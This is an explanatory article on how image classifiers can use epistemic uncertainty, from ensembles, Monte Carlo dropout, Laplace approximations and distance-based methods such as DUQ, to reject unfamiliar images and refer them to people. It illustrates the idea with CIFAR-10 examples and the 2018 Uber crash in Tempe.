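# Using epistemic uncertainty to reject unfamiliar images and defer them to people

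## Why a classifier should refuse some images

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. In classification with rejection, the program can withhold its label when its uncertainty is too high and pass the picture to a person. This suits medical diagnosis, automated driving and other work where a wrong label is worse than taking up a little of someone's time. Rejection helps only if the pictures with high uncertainty are mostly the ones the classifier gets wrong.

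Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting numerical weights, is trained on these photographs and then given a close-up of a house number. None of the ten labels is right, but the network still returns one of them because it can't output anything else.

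### The forced choice

The last layer of the network computes one score for each class, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_{10}}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive and the ten add up to 1, so the classifier has to divide all of the probability among the animals and vehicles, even when the picture shows a house number. Softmax confidence, the largest of the ten probabilities, is therefore always at least 0.1. An output of 0.1 for every class comes closest to "none of these", but it literally means that the picture is equally likely to belong to each of the ten classes.

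Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. If "truck" leads each of the other nine classes by 5, its probability is $1/(1 + 9e^{-5})$, or about 0.94, whether "truck" scores 10 and the others 5, or "truck" scores −1 and the others −6. An image of a house number that fits every class badly can therefore still get a high probability for "truck" if its "truck" score is far enough above the others.

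Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network can be almost certain of its prediction for an input far from its training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to the factor, and the confidence in the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes share the same linear function in that region, a condition that normally trained networks almost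 always meet. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this, because the gaps still grow without limit.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, in which they scaled up images of random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the enlarged values back into the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

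The result was milder for real house numbers. The same network had a test error of 8.87% on CIFAR-10 and an average confidence of 0.949. On house numbers, its average confidence was 0.800, although every label it gave was wrong. This drop in confidence helps somewhat in identifying unfamiliar images, but a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. These figures are for a 2018 network with ordinary training and don't show how well the best current detectors work.

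Adding an eleventh class for everything else is difficult because the training set contains no examples of it, and nobody can collect a fair sample of everything outside the original ten classes. One way around this is to build the extra class into the model's mathematics. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable extra class, confidence shifts from the original classes to the extra one as an input moves far from the training data. This guarantee covers only very distant inputs, and a photograph of a house number, with its pixels in the normal range, may not be far enough away for it to apply.

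### Kinds of unfamiliar image

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source. For example, they may show a class absent from the training set or be a new kind of picture.

The house numbers used to test a CIFAR-10 classifier on unfamiliar images usually come from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street-level photographs that Yuval Netzer and colleagues released in 2011. They are far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) because they look hardly anything like animals or vehicles. CIFAR-100 provides near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training images. Its hundred classes include wolves, foxes, buses and tractors, in photographs of the same size and style as CIFAR-10's.

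Training that lowers confidence on one kind of unfamiliar image may not lower it on another. Hein and colleagues retrained their network to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence then fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on SVHN but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100.

Under covariate shift, the images look different but their correct labels stay within the known classes. CIFAR-10-C, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, applies blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Its main set has fifteen kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. A classifier may well label a blurred truck correctly, so refusing every corrupted image would waste a reviewer's time.

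| Test images | Number | Relation to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Is one of the ten labels correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | ID | Yes |
| CIFAR-10-C | The same 10,000 for each corruption and severity | Covariate shift | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | Near-OOD | No |
| SVHN | 26,032 | Far-OOD | No |

Some in-distribution images are also unfamiliar. A photo of a dog taken from directly above may have few counterparts in the training set, even though it comes from the same source and "dog" is the right answer. Rare but valid images like this tend to receive high uncertainty scores, as the house numbers do, so a system that refuses unfamiliar images will also refuse some valid ones.

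### An ambiguous cat and an unfamiliar digit

CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and even careful people disagree about whether some of them show a cat or a dog. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) classifies both annotator disagreement and sensor noise as aleatoric uncertainty. This uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image or the label, and more training data would not remove it.

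Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with one cat and a hundred dogs. A model trained on it works tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, until someone retrains it with more cat pictures. The house number is a more extreme case. The extra data must be of the right kind, so the model would need labelled digits and a class to put them in, rather than more photographs of dogs.

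Softmax confidence mixes the two. A split of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog is sensible for the smudge, but for the digit it would be an accident of the network's weights, as would 0.94 for truck. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) separate ambiguity rejection, which withholds labels for inputs close to the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which withholds them for inputs far from the training data. One example they cite of novelty rejection is a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set.

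The difference also affects how much a human reviewer can help. Almost anyone can see that a house number is not a truck. But a reviewer who sees only the same 32-pixel image of the smudge may do no better than the network without more information, such as the original photograph.

### What refusal can save

A classifier rejects an image by withholding the automatic label, and defers the rejected image by passing it to a person. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier labels automatically. The Python library *reject* implements this approach for applications where an error can cost more than an expert's help.

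Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images, 900 from CIFAR-10 and 100 house numbers from SVHN. Each wrong label carries a penalty of 1, each referral to a human reviewer carries a penalty of 0.2, and the reviewer is always right, though real reviewers are not. With the error rate that Hein and colleagues measured, labeling every image produces about 80 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 images and 100 on the house numbers, for a total penalty of about 180. Referring all 1,000 images gives a penalty of 200. Referring only the 100 house numbers gives a penalty of about 100, with 80 from the remaining mistakes and 20 from the referrals.

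The softmax cut-off from the same experiment does less well. It would refer 45 CIFAR-10 images and about 22 house numbers, leaving coverage at 93%, but it would still label the other 78 house numbers. The total cost would be between 126 and 171, depending on how many of the 45 CIFAR-10 images the classifier would have mislabelled. With the costs assumed here, referring an image lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of a wrong label is above one in five, so the saving depends on a score that can identify such images.

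### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the collision in detail.

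The vehicle used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Its software faced the same kind of problem as a photograph classifier, although the labels in the crash log came from radar and lidar. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her "vehicle". At 5.2 seconds the lidar label was "other". It then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2, but was never "pedestrian". The software dropped the object's tracking history with each change, so it kept predicting that a person walking steadily across the road would stand still or travel along the next lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2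 seconds before impact. Braking was then delayed by a built-in pause of one second, which Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards where she kept her phone, and had looked up about a second before the collision.

This software could label an object "other" when no specific class fit, and it did so. But it did not predict a direction of travel for these objects, and it treated them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the vehicle's path. It rejected them by withholding a definite label, but did not defer them to a person.

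A referral rule that treated the shifting labels as a sign of uncertainty might have alerted the operator 4.2 seconds before impact, when the label changed from "other" back to "vehicle". The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. An early alert might therefore have helped, although a distracted operator would first have had to look up and work out what was wrong, and the investigators did not test such an alert. The rule would also have brought back the problem of false alarms.

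Referral to a person could not have fixed other failures. Uber's system switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the system was in control. In simulations by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, with no action by the driver. People can also still answer wrongly when they have more time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a driverless car that stopped for a school bus, referred a question about the bus's signals to a remote assistant, and drove on after the assistant mistakenly answered "No".

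### From the reject option to a working system

Ruggieri and Pugnana trace the idea of withholding a decision to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best policy for a classifier that incurs a fixed penalty for each abstention. Chow assumed that the true probabilities of inputs and labels are known, but an image from another source, such as a house number, breaks that assumption. By 1993 researchers were writing about novelty rejection as a separate problem. For neural networks, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple score, the softmax confidence, and tested it on both mistakes and OOD images. They warned that this confidence is misleading on its own, even where it helps to rank one image against another. Later researchers have looked for better scores, often by comparing the predictions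 of several networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes a similar comparison with less computation by using copies of one network saved at different points in its training.

The procedure is much the same for any uncertainty score. The network computes probabilities for the ten classes, and the system then calculates a score $u(x)$ for the image $x$. The baseline score is 1 minus the softmax confidence. The system's operators usually set a threshold $\tau$ beforehand, using images kept out of training. If $u(x)$ is at or below $\tau$, the system labels the image with the most probable class. Otherwise, it withholds the label and sends the image to a person, who may choose one of the ten classes or note that the picture shows a house number.

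## Uncertainty from disagreement among networks

The uncertainty score $u(x)$ can be computed from the predictions of several networks trained on the same photographs. The networks usually give similar probabilities for an ordinary picture of a truck, because the training set contains thousands of labelled trucks. It contains no house numbers, so training does not force the networks to agree on a picture of one. The difference between their predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

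### Many networks fit the same data

A modern image classifier has millions of weights, and very different settings of them can fit the training photographs about equally well. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe such networks as underspecified by their data. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the consequence with a model trained on one period of a sine curve. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong and its estimated uncertainty rises.

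Bayesian statistics has a rule for combining the possible settings. Each setting $w$ receives a probability $p(w \mid D)$, called the posterior, which depends on how well the setting explains the training data $D$ and how plausible it was beforehand. The prediction for an image $x$ is then an average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

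Ordinary training keeps only one setting of a network's weights. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that this is a key reason standard networks are overconfident. Averaging the predictions of many settings should give less certain predictions for unfamiliar inputs, because more functions remain consistent with the training data as an input moves away from it.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Practical methods choose a small number of settings, $w_1$ to $w_M$, and average their probabilities with equal weight:

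$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

Here $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that network $m$ assigns to class $k$. A second network adds little if its predictions match those of the first, so a good method finds networks that all fit the training data but predict differently on other images.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained separately. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty and recommended five networks as a default. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

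1. Create five networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights.
2. Train each one on the full training set, with the photographs in a different random order.
3. Run a new image through all five and record the ten class probabilities from each.
4. Average the probabilities class by class. The class with the highest average becomes the proposed label, and the five separate predictions supply the uncertainty score.

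Varying the starting weights and orderings is enough to make the networks differ, because training can end at many solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the training set, but performance got worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The uncertainty of an ensemble trained on digits from SVHN rose when it was given unfamiliar images of objects from CIFAR-10. But agreement can mislead. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters, they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

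Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. In their view, Bayesian averaging tries to identify the single best model, while an ensemble combines several. Wilson considers the same calculation a form of approximate Bayesian averaging. He argues that ensembles can approximate the Bayesian average better than some explicitly Bayesian methods, because separately trained networks reach distinct solutions while those methods explore only the area around one.

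The main drawback is the extra computation and storage. Five networks need five training runs, five times the storage of one network, and five forward passes per image, where a forward pass is one calculation of a network's output. The training runs are independent, so they can take place in parallel, but this does not reduce the total computation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at each step, which helps keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The system passes the same image through the network $T$ times, sets a new random selection of units to zero each time, and averages the $T$ sets of probabilities. Each pass in effect uses a different,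 smaller network, so the system can compare passes as it would the members of an ensemble.

Gal and Ghahramani justified the procedure by showing that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. They also suggested handing uncertain inputs to a person, for example when a post office sorts letters by postal code.

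Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one stored network, and it works on existing networks that use dropout, but prediction takes $T$ forward passes per image. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, used 30 passes in their experiments and found that ten gave the same results.

The passes in Monte Carlo dropout all use one set of trained weights, and the resulting uncertainty is often too low. In the test with SVHN digits and CIFAR-10 objects, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the method gave overconfident predictions on the unfamiliar objects. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) measured the average uncertainty of a CIFAR-100 network on batches with a growing share of OOD images. The average hardly rose further once over half of a batch was unfamiliar. To address this, they divided the class scores by a constant before each softmax and chose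 the constant on a separate set of images. They report that this made the uncertainty match the error rate much better and made OOD detection more robust.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a network that someone has already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe it in three steps. Ordinary training first finds a good setting of the weights, $w^*$. A second calculation measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$, and turns the answer into a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

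$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the settings tightly there, and wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the third step, the system draws several settings from this Gaussian and averages their predictions, or approximates that average with a formula.

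The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 16 trillion for a network with 4 million weights. One solution is to approximate the matrix. Another is to fix all the earlier layers and apply the Gaussian only to the last one, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) does. If the last layer turns 1,280 features into ten class scores, it has 12,810 parameters, and its Hessian has about 164 million entries. An image then needs only one pass through the earlier layers and a small calculation for each sample. However, the samples all use the same features, so they can differ only in how they convert those features into class scores.

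### Ensembles that share weights

Some ensembles need less computation because their members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to a common set of weights, and MIMO trains several subnetworks inside one network. LoRA-Ensemble freezes a large pretrained network and adds small trainable matrices for each member. Rabanser's method also avoids extra training runs, by using saved copies of one network.

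Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, reduce the number of extra weights further. Their method splits each weight matrix of a pretrained network into three factors:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The matrix $V$ contains perpendicular input directions, $U$ contains the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains a strength for each pair. All members share these directions, but each learns its own strengths, small bias terms and final classification layer. The strengths start with random differences of about 1%, and joint training increases these differences.

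These initial differences need to be small but not zero. In a test on flower photographs, members that started out identical never disagreed. Raising the random variation from 1% to 10% nearly tripled the measured disagreement but lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 76.3%. The method also depends on good pretraining. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the other methods when the network started from random weights.

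Turkoglu and colleagues compared the parameters and computation required by eight-member ensembles on a language task. A singular value ensemble added 1% to the parameters of a single network, while LoRA-Ensemble added 10.3% and a deep ensemble added 700%. Each member of the singular value ensemble still had to process every input, so each prediction took as much arithmetic as with the deep ensemble.

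| Method | Training | Stored weights, relative to one network | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Five full runs | 5 times | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | The same | $T$, often 10 to 30 |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run, then one calculation of the Hessian | The same, plus a matrix for the last layer | 1, plus repeated last-layer calculations |
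| Singular value ensemble of eight | One joint run from a pretrained network | About 1.01 times | 8 |

### Splitting the total uncertainty

All these methods can produce several sets of class probabilities for one image. The usual way to summarise them is with entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of $\ln 10$, or 2.303, when every class has probability 0.1. Averaging several predictions never gives an entropy below the average of their separate entropies, and the gap between the two measures disagreement:

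$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information $I$ estimates epistemic uncertainty. $I$ is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning which network made the prediction. If all the networks give the same probabilities, learning this doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so $I$ is 0.

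Three cases with five networks show how the split works.

| Predictions of the five networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Three give truck 1, two give ship 1 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| All give truck 0.99 and automobile 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first case, the average prediction is also 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Each network's prediction has the same entropy, so the measured disagreement is zero. This pattern fits the cat-or-dog smudge described earlier.

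When three networks give "truck" a probability of 1 and two give "ship" a probability of 1, the average prediction is 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for ship. Its entropy is $-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4$, or 0.673. Each network alone has an entropy of 0, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic. A score based on predictive entropy would be almost the same for this image as for the smudge, while mutual information clearly separates them.

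If the image in the third case is a house number, the method fails. Every network makes nearly the same mistake, so the total uncertainty is only 0.056 and the epistemic part is 0. Neither score is high enough to refer the image to a person, and adding more networks that make the same mistake would not help.

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) equivalently defines mutual information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each network's prediction to the averaged prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the truck-and-ship case, the average is $0.6 \ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 \ln(1/0.4)$, again 0.673.

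They also describe a criticism of the split, which is that total entropy has a fixed maximum, so the aleatoric and epistemic parts limit each other, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty becomes biased whenever epistemic uncertainty is present. Their alternative calculates variances for each class and adds them up. For the truck-and-ship case it gives a total of 0.48, all of it epistemic, and for the cat-and-dog case a total of 0.5, all of it aleatoric. The two approaches agree on these simple examples but can differ on less extreme ones.

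### Limits with a small number of networks

Five networks can express only a limited range of disagreement. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, proved that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of networks, whichever is smaller:

$$I \le \ln(\min(C, N))$$

With ten classes and five networks, epistemic uncertainty can be at most $\ln 5$, or 1.609, which it reaches when each network is certain of a different class. If the averaged prediction is spread evenly over all ten classes, the total uncertainty is 2.303, so at least 0.693 of it must count as aleatoric, even for an image that is unfamiliar but unambiguous. Ten networks raise the limit to 2.303, and adding more does not raise it further.

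If all five networks are completely certain, the epistemic score can take only seven values, because it depends only on how the five votes are divided among the classes. A unanimous vote gives a score of 0, a 4–1 vote gives 0.500 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.673. The other four divisions give 0.950, 1.055, 1.332 and 1.609. Any other score, such as 0.3, requires at least one network to be unsure, which adds some aleatoric uncertainty.

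Christensen and colleagues showed that these impossible combinations occur only when aleatoric uncertainty is at or below $\ln(2)/N$, which is 0.139 for five networks. In that region, the value of one component restricts the possible values of the other. Suppose four networks give "truck" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9, with the other 0.1 on "ship". The total uncertainty is 0.098, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 is epistemic. No other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic part. Christensen and colleagues proved this kind of boundary for two classes and supported it with simulations for more than two.

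On the same boundary, the epistemic part can exceed the aleatoric part only when the total is above about 0.26. Most images that a good classifier is confident about fall below that level. For them, a small epistemic share is partly a result of the arithmetic, so it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about the image.

Using only a few networks also tends to underestimate disagreement. If there were infinitely many trained networks, half certain that an image shows a truck and half certain that it shows a ship, the true mutual information would be 0.693. Two networks drawn at random would agree half the time, so the average estimate would be only 0.347. With five networks, it would be 0.577.

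Christensen and colleagues reduced this bias with the jackknife, a correction that recalculates the score with each network left out in turn. After the correction, average epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 stayed mostly flat as they added networks, except when there were fewer networks than classes. Much of the rise in the uncorrected score therefore came from measuring the same disagreement more accurately.

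### Network size and ensemble size on CIFAR-10

Christensen and colleagues also tested how the two components change in practice. They trained networks on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the last three (horse, ship and truck in the usual order) as OOD images. Because these images are near-OOD, they are a harder test than house numbers. The networks used EfficientNet, an image-classification architecture, in four sizes ranging from 4 million to 41 million parameters. They tested both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

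AUROC measures OOD detection as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding more of the smallest networks improved detection for both the aleatoric and the epistemic score, and raised the epistemic share of total uncertainty.

In larger networks, the epistemic share fell instead, to about 20% in the largest models, as both components shrank. Accuracy and OOD detection still improved. The aleatoric score often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic score did, even though the epistemic score should in theory suit this task better. A score labelled "epistemic" is therefore not always the best choice for finding unfamiliar images.

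### Why epistemic uncertainty shrinks in larger models

Fellaji and Pennerath measured epistemic uncertainty in networks of different sizes, using ensembles of ten simple networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. Both results are surprising because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways, so its possible versions should disagree more.

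*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation based on averaging. If two networks are certain of "truck" and two are certain of "ship", an ensemble of all four has a total uncertainty of 0.693, all of it epistemic. If each "truck" network is first averaged with a "ship" network, both of the resulting pairs give 0.5 for each class. The total uncertainty is still 0.693, but the epistemic part is now 0 because averaging has removed the disagreement within each pair.

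Kirsch observed this effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He regrouped them into 12 pairs, 8 groups of three and so on, up to 2 groups of twelve. Mutual information on SVHN shrank as the groups grew, and its AUROC declined modestly. He suggests that a large network similarly averages over many internal units that would disagree if compared separately. As a test, he extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide MNIST network, and their disagreement came close to that of a real ensemble. This result fits his hypothesis, though he notes that other explanations are possible.

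The limits that Christensen and colleagues found provide a second explanation, which could hold alongside the first. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so more images fall in the low-uncertainty region, where the epistemic part must be the smaller one.

### Why a smaller score need not rank images worse

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two CIFAR-10 photographs have epistemic scores of 0.02 and 0.10, and an image of a house number has 0.30. If a larger model gives all three images scores one-tenth as large, the house number still has the highest score. The ranking gets worse only if the scores shrink unevenly, for example if the house number's score falls to 0.05 while one of the photographs stays at 0.10.

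Turkoglu and colleagues trained ensembles of four on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The deep ensemble's mutual information averaged 0.110 on ID images and 0.354 on OOD images. The singular value ensemble's averages were less than a tenth as large, at 0.007 and 0.026. Yet AUROC was almost the same, at 82.5% for the deep ensemble and 82.7% for the singular value ensemble, in a single run of each. In both cases, average mutual information was more than three times as high on OOD images as on ID images. Kirsch likewise found that wider MNIST networks had lower mutual information but slightly better AUROC.

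Uneven shrinkage does happen, however. Fellaji and Pennerath tested simple CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images, so house numbers tended to receive lower uncertainty scores than ordinary photographs. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which the researchers could not explain. Large networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well.

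Smaller scores can require a different threshold $\tau$ even when the ranking is no worse. A cut-off of 0.2 lies between the two averages for Turkoglu and colleagues' deep ensemble, but their singular value ensemble would accept most of the OOD images at that cut-off. Operators therefore have to set the threshold again whenever they change the type, size or number of networks.

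## Uncertainty from a single network

Ensembles take a lot of computation, so researchers have developed methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network and one forward pass per image. Some methods measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. Others train the network to output an amount of evidence along with the class probabilities.

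### Distance from the training images

A network's earlier layers convert an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the ten class scores from them. ResNet-18, a common architecture for CIFAR-10, produces 512 features. Training determines what each feature represents by adjusting the layers until the last one can separate the classes. Images of trucks therefore end up with similar features and form a cluster in a 512-dimensional space, while images of ships form another.

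Features are easier to compare than pixels. Moving a truck two pixels to the left changes most pixel values but should barely change the features. The likelihood of an image under a model of whole images has also failed as a test for OOD images, according to earlier research cited in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020).

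Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues note in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that an image's distance from the training data in feature space, like epistemic uncertainty, falls when similar images are added to the training set. An image of a house number may lie far from every cluster at first, but it has close neighbours after the network is trained on labelled house numbers. Valdenegro-Toro describes the same idea in terms of density, saying that epistemic uncertainty should be high where training features are sparse.

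Distance is only a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, because it doesn't compare the different weight settings that fit the data. Its usefulness also depends on the early layers placing unfamiliar images away from familiar ones.

### DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues named their method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), because it makes one pass with fixed weights. It removes the softmax and gives each class a centroid, a point that marks the centre of the class. DUQ handles an image $x$ as follows:

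1. The network computes the features $f(x)$.
2. For each class $c$, a learned matrix $W_c$ converts the features into a vector of $n$ numbers.
3. A kernel, here a function that turns distance into similarity, compares this vector with the centroid $e_c$:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. The class with the largest $K_c$ becomes the proposed label. The uncertainty score depends on the distance to that centroid, and $u(x) = 1 - \max_c K_c$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

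The kernel value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used a length scale of 0.1 in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. At that scale, a typical gap of 0.1 per coordinate gives a kernel value of 0.61, and a gap of 0.3 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax outputs, the ten values don't have to add up to 1, so DUQ can indicate that an image fits none of the classes by giving all ten a value close to 0.

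Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_c \left[ y_c \ln K_c + (1 - y_c) \ln(1 - K_c) \right]$$

This pulls an image towards the centroid of its class and pushes it away from the other nine. After each batch of images, every centroid also shifts slightly towards the average position of its class in that batch, with 99% to 99.9% of the weight on earlier batches. Researchers tried kernel-based networks in the 1990s but soon dropped them, partly because the centroids were unstable. The slow averaging largely solved this for CIFAR-10, but Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ's training to converge on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

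Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated DUQ on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. DUQ was certain only near the crescents. A deep ensemble was also certain far from any data, because its networks agreed almost everywhere except along the boundary between the two classes.

### Feature collapse

DUQ's classification loss is computed only on training images, so it does not determine where the features of a house number will land. They may land in the middle of the truck cluster, which Van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. Classification encourages this because a network can label trucks well while discarding every detail that does not help separate the ten classes. If those details include the ones that distinguish a house number from a truck, no score computed from the features can tell the two apart.

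To prevent collapse, researchers try to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images. For any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, the aim is

$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \le \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The upper limit makes the features smooth: a little noise cannot move a truck far from the other trucks. The lower limit makes them sensitive, so two different images cannot land on the same point. Smoothness alone still allows collapse, since a network that gives every image the same features is perfectly smooth. With sensitivity alone, a trace of noise could throw a truck out of its cluster, and distance would say little about familiarity.

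Strong smoothing can make things worse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, apply a theorem about random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. If a function stretches distances by a factor of at most $\tau$, the chance that its output lies more than $t$ from the average output is at most $2\exp(-t^2/2\tau^2 s^2)$. For $s = t = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, this is below 0.1%, so nearly all inputs get almost the same output. The theorem covers only the upper limit on stretching, so it does not show that a network with both an upper and a lower limit will collapse in this way. Their own method drops the explicit limits and describes each image by its similarity to a set of learned reference points.

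DUQ encourages both properties with a gradient penalty, which it adds to the loss:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

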